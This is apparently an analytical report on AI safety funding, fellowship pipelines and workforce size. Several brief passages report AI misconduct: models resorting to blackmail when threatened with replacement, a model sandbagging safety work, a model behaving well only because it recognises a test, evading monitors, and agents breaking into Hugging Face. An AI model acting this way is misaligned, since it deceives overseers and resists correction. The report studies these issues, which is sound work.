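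Anthropic's long-term contracts are a better guide to what it will spend. In September, Huxiu put their potential cost at up to $517 billion, mostly over the next ten years. A month later, Mowshowitz put the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Spread evenly over ten years, these totals would be $52 billion to $80 billion a year, three to four times its current rate of spending. Adding them to the $600 billion would count some spending twice, because cloud companies buy many of the chips that AI companies then rent.

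For safety, the narrow definition covers only the $270 million from donors and governments. The wide definition adds two guesses about companies. The first is that the 373 safety staff in Olson's count cost $1 million each, which adds about $370 million. The second is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use as much computing for safety as Anthropic might, which adds $1.6 billion for the three companies. This brings the wide total to about $2.25 billion, excluding OpenAI's monitoring. For capability, the second row of the table is based on the assumption that a fifth of capital spending supports research.

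| Money for capability | Safety, narrow ($270 million) | Safety, wide ($2.25 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All US capital spending on AI ($600 billion) | 2,200 to 1 | 270 to 1 |
| The part that supports research, if it is a fifth ($120 billion) | 440 to 1 | 53 to 1 |

The largest ratio in the table is about 42 times the smallest, though the arithmetic behind all four is correct. Other comparisons give more extreme results. Dividing $600 billion by the American institute's $10 million gives 60,000 to 1, and Russell's figure seems to come from the same calculation. Comparing the 94% of Anthropic's research computing that goes to other work with the 6% that goes to safety gives about 16 to 1.

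Undisclosed company spending matters more than any other unknown on the safety side. If companies spent nothing of their own on safety, the ratio of total capital spending to safety spending would be 2,200 to 1. To bring that ratio down to 100 to 1, they would have to spend about $5.7 billion a year on safety. That is more than the guesses above imply, but OpenAI's monitoring could account for a third of it if the company applied it to $10 billion of computing. Anthropic may devote more of its computing to safety than its rivals do, in which case multiplying its share by three overstates the total.

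All four ratios in the table still show much more money going into capability. The narrow ratio has almost certainly worsened since 2020, because outside money for safety has grown about fivefold, from $50 million to $270 million, while spending on capability has grown from billions to hundreds of billions.

*Safety Research & Resources* projects that safety funding will reach about $1 billion a year by 2028 if current trends continue. But its own estimate of $250 million to $400 million in 2025, growing at 25% a year, would reach only $490 million to $780 million in 2028. If company spending counts, annual funding probably passed $1 billion some time ago.

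### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This is the most prominent proposal for closing the gap. Russell and David Krueger, who had objected to Hilton's headcount, are co-authors.

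Bengio and colleagues argue that safety needs research of its own. A company can make a model more capable by training a bigger one with more computing power, but many safety problems can't be solved this way. Some kinds of unreliability persist or get worse as models grow, and a more capable model is better at exploiting weaknesses in the tests meant to catch it. Bengio and colleagues also point out that few people have worked on many of these problems, so more effort may well lead to progress. But they say nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time.

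The argument also depends on timing. If the research isn't ready when dangerous systems arrive, developers will have to choose between releasing unsafe models and falling behind competitors who take more risks. Bengio and colleagues think being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

None of this explains why the share should be a third in particular. The paper calls the share "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which is true only if capability research also gets about a third and the rest goes to something else, such as turning models into products. If everything outside safety is capability research, capabilities would get twice as much as safety. The fraction seems to have been chosen to convey that safety should be a main activity, rather than calculated.

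The proposal also covers more than most safety headcounts do. Besides oversight, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, it includes reducing bias, reflecting the values of the people AI affects, and defending society against influence operations. A company could count much of its existing work on fairness and abuse towards the proposed one-third. Anthropic's 6% may be based on a narrower definition, so the gap could be smaller than the apparent factor of 5.5.

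Still, the increase would be large. If half of Anthropic's computing goes to research, a third of that is about $3 billion a year, or nearly $5 million for each of the 604 technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list. Giving it all to the same 604 people would not be a good use of the money. A company could move computing power quickly, but finding researchers who know what to do with it would take longer. Outside the companies, there is also a shortage of people to assess grants. A share that rises by a few percentage points a year would be easier to spend well and to check than a jump from 6% to 33%.

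The economist Charles Jones gets a much larger sum by asking how much spending the risk would justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP each year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

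For the United States, 5% of GDP is around $1.5 trillion a year, more than twice the expected capital spending on AI. It's hard to imagine a research programme that could use so much. The figure makes more sense in light of Jones's other comparison, with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That cost came from lost economic activity, not from paying scientists. A society that took Jones's argument seriously might likewise bear most of the cost by building AI more slowly.

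One reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest people, save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times less than $10 million, and the result is far more certain. This is a serious objection for a donor who wants to save as many people alive today as possible. It is less serious for governments, which already pay rich-country prices to make their own roads and factories safer.

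### What capability money buys

Most money on the capability side buys chips, buildings and electricity rather than research, and much of that equipment is used to serve customers. A data centre that helps accountants fill in spreadsheets adds to the $600 billion even though it contributes nothing to research. Spending on safety research outside the companies goes largely to salaries. Comparing the two totals therefore makes the gap in research effort look larger than it is.

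By the earlier estimate, AI companies have about 25 researchers on other subjects for each technical safety researcher, and at Anthropic the split of research computing is about 16 to 1. Both ratios are roughly a hundred times smaller than 2,200 to 1. Figures like these, though rough, are a better measure of how neglected safety research is compared with other AI research.

Capital spending figures also inflate the dollar ratio because they include a chip's full price in the year of purchase, even though the chip will run for several years. A researcher's salary, by contrast, is paid every year. When spending rises as fast as it has lately, capability looks more expensive than it would if each chip's cost were spread over its working life.

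But if Bengio and colleagues are right that computing power advances capability more readily than safety, a dollar spent on chips may increase the risk more than a dollar spent on safety salaries reduces it. Customers' payments matter too, because they finance the next model. Anthropic's computing expense was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and without that revenue it probably couldn't have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The $600 billion is a fair measure of how hard the industry is pushing to advance capability, though it is a poor measure of research effort.

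*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the chance of catastrophe, but limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Extra computing power for safety research can come from capability research or from serving customers.

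Taking safety computing from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but also prolongs the period of danger and keeps customers waiting for better models. If customers will gain a great deal from the finished models, delay hurts them more than giving up some service now, so safety computing should come from customers alone. If they will gain less, some should come from capability research as well.

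In the model's baseline, moving computing from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one further percentage point. These percentages can't be used as forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. The model is more useful for showing that a large customer business, although it distorts the spending ratio, also provides computing power that a company or a regulator could turn to safety without first buying more chips.

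## The training fellowships of 2026: who is entering the field

In spring 2026, a review of hiring in AI safety on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. That is about twice the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field in September 2025. The programmes' own records suggest that many fellows don't go on to work full time on safety. If most did, the headcounts would already be badly out of date. The records also suggest that a count based on a list of organisations would miss many of the fellows who do.

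### How a fellowship works

A fellowship pays people to spend a few months on a research project under a mentor, usually someone at a safety organisation or an AI company. MATS, one of the largest, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and provided housing, meals, a research manager, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The autumn programme lasted 10 weeks and was part of a move to three cohorts a year (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*).

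Other programmes vary in length and pay. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists LASR Labs in London at 13 weeks for £15,000 and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley at five months for $8,400 a month. AI companies now run fellowships too. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* lists the company's fellowship at four months for $3,850 a week and reports that over 40% of the first cohort later joined the company full time. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship to run from September 2026 to February 2027.

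MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes its summer 2026 selection round, which drew 2,203 applicants. A language model screened out about a tenth who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on criteria such as research skills and technical ability, which left 804. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants. The spring reviewer had found programme staff very sceptical of letting AI judge applications, but the model's scores eliminated more than half of MATS's applicants.

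Using data that were still unpublished, the reviewer found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* also gives a rate of about 3% for the Pivotal fellowship. cleverhack repeats estimated acceptance rates of 3% to 10% for selective full-time programmes, about 20% for part-time remote ones and 1.6% for Anthropic's.

Given these rates, a large share of the 2,000 fellows probably attend less selective, part-time programmes. If every programme accepted 3% of applications, filling 2,000 places would take about 67,000 applications, 30 times as many as MATS received for its summer cohort. That is possible, since people apply to several programmes, but it seems less likely. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would account for only 360 of the fellows.

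### How many fellows stay

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security (*Apply to MATS 9.0*). The reviewer doubted that other programmes match this rate, because MATS is prestigious and may be better at placing people in jobs. Retention is probably lower after short or remote programmes, and after those that admit people less committed to the cause.

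Clay also estimated about 80%, based on *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships. He warned that he had produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. The dataset includes only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to list it. About 30 of the 647 worked at leading AI companies but not on safety teams, so a fellowship can also lead to capability work.

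Results look worse soon after a programme ends. Some MATS fellows stay on for an extension, and *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of those in the spring 2024 extension were working full time on AI safety within five months. Another 17% had not found a job by December 2024. The 123 alumni who answered a later survey reported better outcomes, but MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper bound.

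Some alumni also work on AI safety without an employer. In an earlier survey, 49% of alumni were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently (*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*). The total of 78% is close to the 80% that MATS now advertises, but more than a third of these people were independent researchers, who would not appear on any organisation's staff list. In the spring 2024 group, a third were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD, and only 6% worked at technical safety organisations.

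### Can the field absorb a thousand people a year?

If even half of 2,000 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,000 people in one year, nearly as many as McAleese counted in 2025. But at 26% annual growth, the organisations on his list would add only about 290 people. Either his count is far too low, or many fellows attend more than one programme, attend only part time or don't find jobs.

Repeat fellowships explain only a little of the gap. Of all alumni in Clay's data, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one after the fellowship he was looking at. These fellowships could be years apart, so the share who take two in the same year is probably smaller. On the other hand, people may leave less competitive programmes off their profiles.

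Part-time programmes could explain much more. The hypothetical example below assumes that 800 of the 2,000 places are full time, that 15% of all places go to people who hold another place, and that 60% of full-time fellows and 15% of part-time fellows go on to full-time safety work.

| | Full-time programmes | Part-time programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in 2026 | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
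| Different people | 680 | 1,020 | 1,700 |
| Go on to full-time safety work | 410 | 150 | 560 |
| Join an organisation | 260 | 95 | 355 |

Only two of the inputs have any basis in data. The 60% is close to the result for the spring 2024 extension, and the last row uses the ratio of employed to independent researchers in the earlier MATS survey.

In this example, organisations take on about 355 fellows. That is not far above the 290 people McAleese's list would gain, and organisations also have to replace staff who leave. So 2,000 fellows a year can be consistent with a roughly correct count of people working at organisations. Another 200 or so people a year would start full-time safety work outside any organisation. After a few years they would be a sizeable group, even if some later found jobs.

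The result depends heavily on how many part-time fellows stay. If half of them stayed instead of 15%, organisations would have to take on about 580 fellows a year, and McAleese's list would look much too short.

The programmes could settle this by combining their admission lists, removing duplicates and checking where each person works a year or two later. If many fellows had jobs at organisations missing from McAleese's list, the count would be too low. If many were back in their old jobs or still looking for work, the forecast of 2,000 would be a poor guide to the size of the field. Admission lists would be better than LinkedIn profiles because they include people who no longer mention the fellowship.

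Such a check wouldn't show how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. MATS could get a rough idea by tracking the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list, whom mentors had also ranked. If they go into safety work about as often as the people who received offers, the fellowship adds fewer people to the field than its alumni figures suggest.

### What newcomers are training in

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) examines the subjects open to newcomers. Garg, who had been applying to fellowship programmes mostly without success, collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp list publicly, and labelled each by research theme. Garg sees each project as a bet by a senior researcher, and thinks that together they show where the field is placing its bets on the next generation.

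Fellowship projects should show a change in the field's direction earlier than conference papers do, because newcomers choose them before the research starts. A paper also has to satisfy reviewers, who may prefer subjects with established methods, while a project needs only a mentor who thinks it worthwhile. But a list of projects doesn't show how many people work on each subject, since one project may have a single fellow and another a whole team.

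MATS does count people, though only by broad track, and applicants could choose more than one. Of the 126 people who received offers for summer 2026, 107 (85%) had chosen the empirical track, which mostly means experiments on models. Theory was chosen by 36, technical governance by 20, policy and strategy by 17, and compute infrastructure by six. This emphasis on experiments matches the published research, in which interpretability, alignment training and attacks on models dominate.

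However, some fellows work on subjects that hardly appear at the main conferences, such as model organisms. Anthropic describes projects in which its fellows tested whether models would resort to blackmail when threatened with replacement, and whether one model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. Biological risk is also rare at these conferences, so even a handful of fellows in the biosecurity track that MATS added in autumn 2026 could noticeably increase the number of papers on it.

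MATS's winter 2027 programme has seven tracks, including one on security and one for people who want to start or run organisations (MATS, *Find your fit in AI safety research*). These two additions match the shortages employers describe more closely than another empirical track would.

### Hundreds of applicants and unfilled posts

Fellows are mostly early in their careers. In the earlier MATS survey, 40% of alumni had a bachelor's as their highest degree and another 40% had a master's. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that organisations mainly want people who can lead work independently. In another set of 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders said this is because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with money to hire may still have nobody to train the people it hires.

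If 1,000 juniors entered technical research in a year and each mentor could take three, they would need about 330 mentors, more than half of the 604 technical staff McAleese counted. AI tools make the problem worse for juniors, who often accept bad model-written code that experienced engineers notice. The organisations also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

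The spring reviewer found shortages in several other roles as well:

- Research managers are particularly hard to find, although they needn't be outstanding researchers themselves.
- Operations roles such as head of operations need someone who is both experienced and committed to the mission, but candidates tend to be committed juniors or experienced people with little interest in AI safety.
- Governance organisations want people who understand both the technology and how governments work. Citizenship rules and the need to live in Washington or Brussels narrow the choice further.
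- Grantmakers number only 30 to 60 worldwide, and funders leave promising projects without money because nobody has time to assess them.

The reviewer was least sure about governance, where public information is scarce, and found no solid data for the common belief that the field lacks founders and leaders. Much of the material on hiring comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so it may reflect what those two organisations see.

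Fellowships do little to fill most of these posts because they select for research ability. Someone who would make a good programme manager is unlikely to get into one, and so lacks the knowledge of the field that employers usually want, though organisations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. There are 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy. The reviewer guesses that they train several hundred people a year, but they can't quickly produce people with ten years of experience in government.

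Employers may also be making the shortage worse. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals and seven leaders or recruiters, describes one post that drew 670 applications. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who appeared immediately qualified, yet posts in the field stay open for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

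That caution is partly justified. At one organisation, candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. The professionals in the study averaged 15 years' experience, but mostly in other fields. Many had come forward after reading an earlier article by the same authors, so they may have been unusually frustrated. Still, if the field is short of experienced managers and administrators, it seems wasteful to keep such people waiting for months.

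Pay may help attract senior researchers. MATS now offers residencies of six to 24 months, at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, for people with their own long-term research plans. It takes up to 30 residents a year, so even if each of them mentored three fellows, they would supervise only 90 of the year's 2,000.

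## How many people would be enough: comparisons with past large projects

Whether the field needs another 2,000 trainees a year depends on how many people the problem takes. McAleese and a commenter discussed this under his 2025 count, after the commenter had compared his 1,100 people with the number of green jobs. McAleese replied that comparable efforts vary enormously, from one person for Newton's law of gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. He thought the closest parallels were recent projects with a specific technical challenge:

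- the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers
- CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with about 3,000 researchers on site
- the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine, with about 2,000 researchers
- the fusion experiment ITER, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists

He concluded that "a few thousand talented and focused people" can make progress on a major technical problem. The commenter agreed that this might be enough but thought having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

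### Checking the figures

McAleese got his numbers from ChatGPT with web search. They are roughly the right size, but they don't all count the same thing.

The *NASA Historical Data Book* (put online by NASA, 2023) gives a total of 411,000 people at NASA and its contractors in June 1965, including those who worked on aeronautics and scientific satellites. About 285,000 of them (69.3%) worked on human spaceflight, and some of those worked on Gemini, the programme before Apollo. Apollo had 88% of NASA's own human spaceflight posts. If contractors divided their staff the same way, about 250,000 people worked on Apollo.

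Other histories also blur the distinction between Apollo and NASA as a whole. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* describes 376,700 contractor employees in 1965 as working on Apollo, up from 36,500 in 1960. But Kennedy didn't announce the goal of a Moon landing until 1961, so the figures must cover all of NASA's work. Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives figures that add up to 433,000 people at the peak, again for the whole agency.

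Most of these people were not researchers either. Scientists and engineers on all NASA programmes numbered 86,100 in 1965, which was 21% of the workforce. The same adjustments give about 50,000 scientists and engineers for Apollo, or roughly 80 for each of the 604 technical staff on McAleese's list.

The figure of 3,000 for the Human Genome Project probably comes from the author list of its final paper. NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence* (2004), a press release from the institute that led the project in the United States, says that more than 2,800 researchers shared authorship. They took part at some point over 13 years, so the number working on it at any one time was much smaller. If each worked on it full time for three years, the average was about 650 people at a time. Eric Lander, one of the project's leaders, spoke of "hundreds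 of scientists".

CERN's numbers have a similar problem. LHC Closer's *CERN in short*, which takes its text from CERN's website, reports about 12,000 visiting scientists. If they spent an average of three months a year on CERN work, that would equal about 3,000 FTEs, but the average could easily be higher or lower.

| Project | McAleese's figure | What the figure seems to cover | Researchers at one time |
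|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 400,000 | Everyone at NASA and its contractors | About 50,000 scientists and engineers in 1965 |
| Human Genome Project | 3,000 | Co-authors over 13 years | About 650, if each gave three years |
| CERN | 3,000 on site, 15,000 collaborators | Probably visitors for the most part | About 3,000, if 12,000 visitors each gave three months a year |

The corrections mostly help McAleese's argument, since the Human Genome Project may have needed fewer full-time researchers than AI safety already has. His choice of projects is a bigger weakness, because people remember the projects that worked, and a list of successes can't show how often projects with a few thousand people fail. The one unfinished project on his list, ITER, has been under way since 2006 with about 5,000 people in total and has not yet produced a fusion reaction.

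NASA's records also give some support to the commenter's view that AI safety could be using its existing resources much faster. The number of scientists and engineers on NASA's programmes rose from 10,800 in June 1960 to 86,100 five years later, or about 51% a year. The number of technical AI safety staff has grown about half as fast. NASA grew so quickly mainly by hiring contractors, who employed 84% of its scientists and engineers in 1965. AI safety has no comparable industry to hire from, unless it recruits from the companies that build AI.

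### An agreed goal and a way to tell success

Apollo and the genome project both had a goal that everyone understood. Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo Engineers Discuss What It Took to Land on the Moon* quotes the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on Kennedy's announcement: "Everyone knows what the moon is, what this decade is". For the genome project, NHGRI defined a finished sequence as one with fewer than one error in 10,000 letters, and the final version had about one in 100,000. Managers with targets like these can divide up the work, see which parts are late and stop when they have finished.

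AI safety researchers agree on much less. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the published research, found a broad range of motivations and argues that the field extends well beyond existential threats. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical research on AI safety and security. They favoured early warning and monitoring, including tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents. This shows some agreement about what to do next, but it falls well short of a single shared goal.

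There has been progress towards a shared agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) combines proposals from several earlier frameworks. Its editors revised it over several rounds with comments from people in universities, AI companies, government and civil society. But a document that dozens of people can all accept tends to include everyone's subject, so it is more useful for deciding what belongs in the field than for deciding how many people each subject needs.

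The lack of a test for success is harder to fix. Apollo's engineers knew they had succeeded when the astronauts came home. A safety team can check that a monitor catches misbehaviour the team has planted, but that doesn't show it would catch a model that hides its misbehaviour. A model may also behave well only because it recognises the test. A method that works on one model also has to work on the next, more capable one, so the team may never be able to stop.

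This makes it risky to use headcounts from those projects to estimate how many people AI safety needs. A few thousand people who agree on the target may achieve more than ten thousand who don't. Neil Armstrong told a gathering of former Apollo staff that something really big becomes unstoppable when leadership, threat, economy and talent coincide. A headcount is a poor measure of talent and doesn't measure the other three.

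### What diminishing returns imply

We can also judge the right number by how much the next person would achieve. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the people working on a problem does as much good as the last, it is best to divide people among problems in proportion to each problem's size, meaning the good that one doubling does.

Suppose there are 110 people and two problems, and that problem A is ten times as large as problem B. The rule puts 100 people on A and ten on B. With natural logarithms, the total good is

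10 × ln(people on A) + ln(people on B)

Moving one person from B to A gains 0.100 and loses 0.105. Moving one from A to B gains 0.095 and loses 0.101. Either move loses slightly more than it gains, so the proportional split is best.

It follows that a very large problem should have many more people working on it than a small one, and can still be a good choice for the next person even if it is less neglected. But the rule gives only the ratio between the sizes of two fields. If there are roughly 14,000 climate researchers, and doubling the AI safety field would do about a fifth as much good as doubling climate research, then the right number of people in AI safety is about 3,000. This assumes that 14,000 is the right number of climate researchers, which nobody has shown.

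To estimate how many people would be enough, we need to compare adding one more person with another use of the same money. An AI safety worker costs about $270,000 a year, or $2.7 million over ten years. At $5,000 a life, GiveWell's recommended charities could save 540 people with that money. By this standard, the field is large enough once adding another person for ten years would prevent fewer than 540 expected deaths. The table below is hypothetical. It counts only the 8 billion people alive today and assumes that everyone in the field stays for ten years.

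| Cut in extinction risk from each doubling of the field | Expected deaths prevented by each doubling | Number of people that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 million | 214,000 |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 21,000 |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.001 points | 80,000 | 210 |

A workforce of between 1,100 and 3,000 is about right for someone who thinks that doubling it again would cut the risk by roughly 0.01 percentage points. It would do so if the total risk were 0.1% and a doubling solved a tenth of the problem. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and also thinks a doubling would solve a tenth of the problem should want about 214,000 people. Disagreement about how many people are enough therefore comes almost entirely from disagreement about how large the risk is and how much research can reduce it.

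The table also shows that having too few people is the worse error, as the commenter claims, only for people who already think the risk is substantial. Another 10,000 people would cost $2.7 billion a year, less than half a percent of what American companies are expected to invest in AI in 2026. If the risk is anything like 10%, that is a small amount to spend on reducing it. But in the bottom row of the table, most of the money would be wasted, and GiveWell's charities could have used ten years of that spending to save 5.4 million lives.

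There are good reasons to doubt that returns are logarithmic when a field is very small or very large. Some projects achieve almost nothing until they reach a minimum size, just as a rocket that gets only halfway to the Moon is worth very little. If AI safety is like that, a small field could be nearly useless, and the next thousand people could be very valuable. In very large organisations, further growth can slow decisions. According to Smithsonian magazine, the astronaut Gordon Cooper recalled that in NASA's early days a group could agree on a complete change in fifteen minutes, and that a few years later the same change took a month.

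The formula also leaves out time. Someone who joins in 2035 counts as much as someone who joins today, but will be too late to help if dangerous systems are built before then.

### Do twenty people do half the work?

The total number of people hardly matters if a handful of them produce most of the progress. McAleese made a version of this argument in 2022, using Price's law to suggest that 20 out of 400 people might be making half of the contributions. The law takes the square root of the total, which gives 33 people out of 1,100 and 55 out of 3,000.

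He took this to mean that output grows only linearly while the field grows exponentially. A reader pointed out that the square root of an exponential is still an exponential. If the field grows by 26% a year, its square root grows by 12%. That would still be a serious loss. If each leading researcher's output stayed fixed, growth from 400 people to 1,100 would nearly triple the field but raise total output by only two thirds.

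But Price's law describes how output is divided among researchers at one moment. It doesn't imply that each leading researcher's output stays fixed when more people join. Under Lotka's law, which McAleese adopted later, twice as many people write twice as many posts. Both laws concern the number of publications, but one paper that solves an important problem may be worth more than fifty that don't. There is no evidence that either law applies to progress in making AI safe.

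Even if 20 people matter most, nobody can reliably identify them in advance. The organisation that saw candidates with impressive CVs do badly in its work trials could not do this even for one post. A field may need hundreds of newcomers to find a few exceptional researchers. Those few rely on engineers, managers and junior colleagues who appear lower down the author list or not at all. The law is more a reason to care about who joins and what helps them than to keep the field small.

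### What AI researchers think

Many people who know AI well don't think the risk is large enough to justify a bigger field. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects their arguments, including the view that work on war, climate change, pandemics and injustice should have priority for people and money. On that view, the present workforce may be adequate or too large.

Surveys measure how common such views are, though the results depend heavily on the question and on who is asked. The most recent, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds. Its 272 international experts judged 18 out of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if people carry on as usual. Risks that high would justify a much larger field. But people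 who agree to take part in a long study of AI risk probably worry about it more than most.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression. It reports a broader survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of 4,260 people who had written AI papers. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. When asked what worried them most, 3% gave an answer about existential risk and 4% one about alignment and control. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) came up more often.

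O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. It shows that few AI researchers consider extinction their top worry, but not that the other 97% think the danger negligible, because each person named only one worry. Someone who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction 5% likely could reasonably name misinformation. Some answers about malicious use may also concern weapons or attacks on a scale that AI safety researchers work on. Only 7.6% of the people invited took part, and they answered two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

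*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey from 2023, covered how much safety research there should be, while O'Donovan and colleagues didn't report any question about this. Of the 1,329 people who answered, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, and the other 30% wanted no change or less. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future, at 5% or 10% depending on the wording. If each doubling solves a tenth of the problem, even a 5% chance would justify a field of about 107,000 people.

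Yet the same researchers did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Over half called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than those other problems. These views are consistent, because people can think a problem is important and still believe that the time to solve it comes later, or that nobody knows how to start.

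Support for more safety research rose between 2016 and 2019 and has since been steady. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 68% of 524 machine-learning researchers wanted safety to have higher priority in 2019, compared with 47% in 2016. They warned that a new definition of safety might explain some of the rise. It probably doesn't explain much, because people in the 2023 survey who saw a definition matching the earlier surveys answered much like the rest.

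The survey asked AI researchers whether safety deserved more priority than it had at the time, and safety's share of conference papers has risen several-fold since 2023. Someone who wanted more then could be satisfied today, so none of this shows that most AI researchers want a bigger field now. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey ran again in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" at the end of October 2025.

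### AI systems as researchers

All these comparisons assume that people do the research, which is less and less true at the leading AI companies. In the week in July 2026 that Anthropic reported on, AI-run research used twice as much computing power as safety work did. The two categories overlap, but the figures don't measure how much safety research AI did.

Other evidence on AI doing safety research is mostly about particular tasks. Silva and Oduro saved a great deal of labour by using a language model to sort papers. At two minutes per abstract, a person would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work, just for the first pass through the nearly 70,000 abstracts. But language models did poorly when the AI Safety Research Tracker used them to judge relevance to existential risk, which is the judgement that matters most when choosing what to study.

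Experts disagree about how much progress would speed up if AI could automate AI research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters about this in a 2025 pilot survey. METR (2025) noted that some people expect the effect to transform the economy, while others doubt it would be so dramatic. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave roughly even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

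Forecasts of this kind have tended to predict slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one recent set.

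AI systems that can do research add to capability work as well as safety work. If they make every researcher three times as productive, the ratio of capability to safety work stays the same. There is reason to expect capability research to gain more, because AI agents work best when they can try something, get a score and try again. Capability research has many scores to use, such as the speed of a training run or a benchmark result, but much of safety research has none, for the same reason that researchers can't say when the field's work will be finished. People also have to check an AI's safety work more carefully, since a misaligned system could do it badly on purpose.

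Even if AI speeds up safety research and the research leading to dangerous systems equally, safety may fall behind. Suppose safety needs eight years of research followed by two years of testing and lawmaking that AI can't shorten, and dangerous systems are 12 years away. Safety would be ready two years early. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, safety takes four years, two for research and two for testing and lawmaking, but dangerous systems arrive after three. Safety would then be ready a year late.

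The best argument on the other side is that AI could supply the experienced supervisors that safety research most lacks and can't train quickly. A company with an AI system able to do this work could run a thousand copies of it within days. Safety research might then gain more than capability research, which already has plenty of skilled staff. This depends on the AI having good judgement and being trustworthy enough, and so far the evidence is stronger for routine work than for work that needs judgement.

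As AI takes over more of the research, the balance between safety and capability will depend less on how many people work on each and more on how much computing power each gets. The ratio of other researchers to safety researchers is about 25 to 1 at the large companies, while the ratio for computing power at Anthropic is about 16 to 1. The computing ratio is somewhat better for safety, and a company can change it much faster than it can hire and train researchers. If AI did nearly all the work, a company that gave safety a third of its research budget, as Bengio and colleagues call for, could use most of the money without waiting for the field to grow.

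People would still have to decide which problems the AI systems work on, check the results and refuse to release a model that isn't safe. Nobody has estimated how many people that would take. It could be far fewer than work in the field now if the AI's work is easy to check, or far more if a team of experts has to go through every important result.
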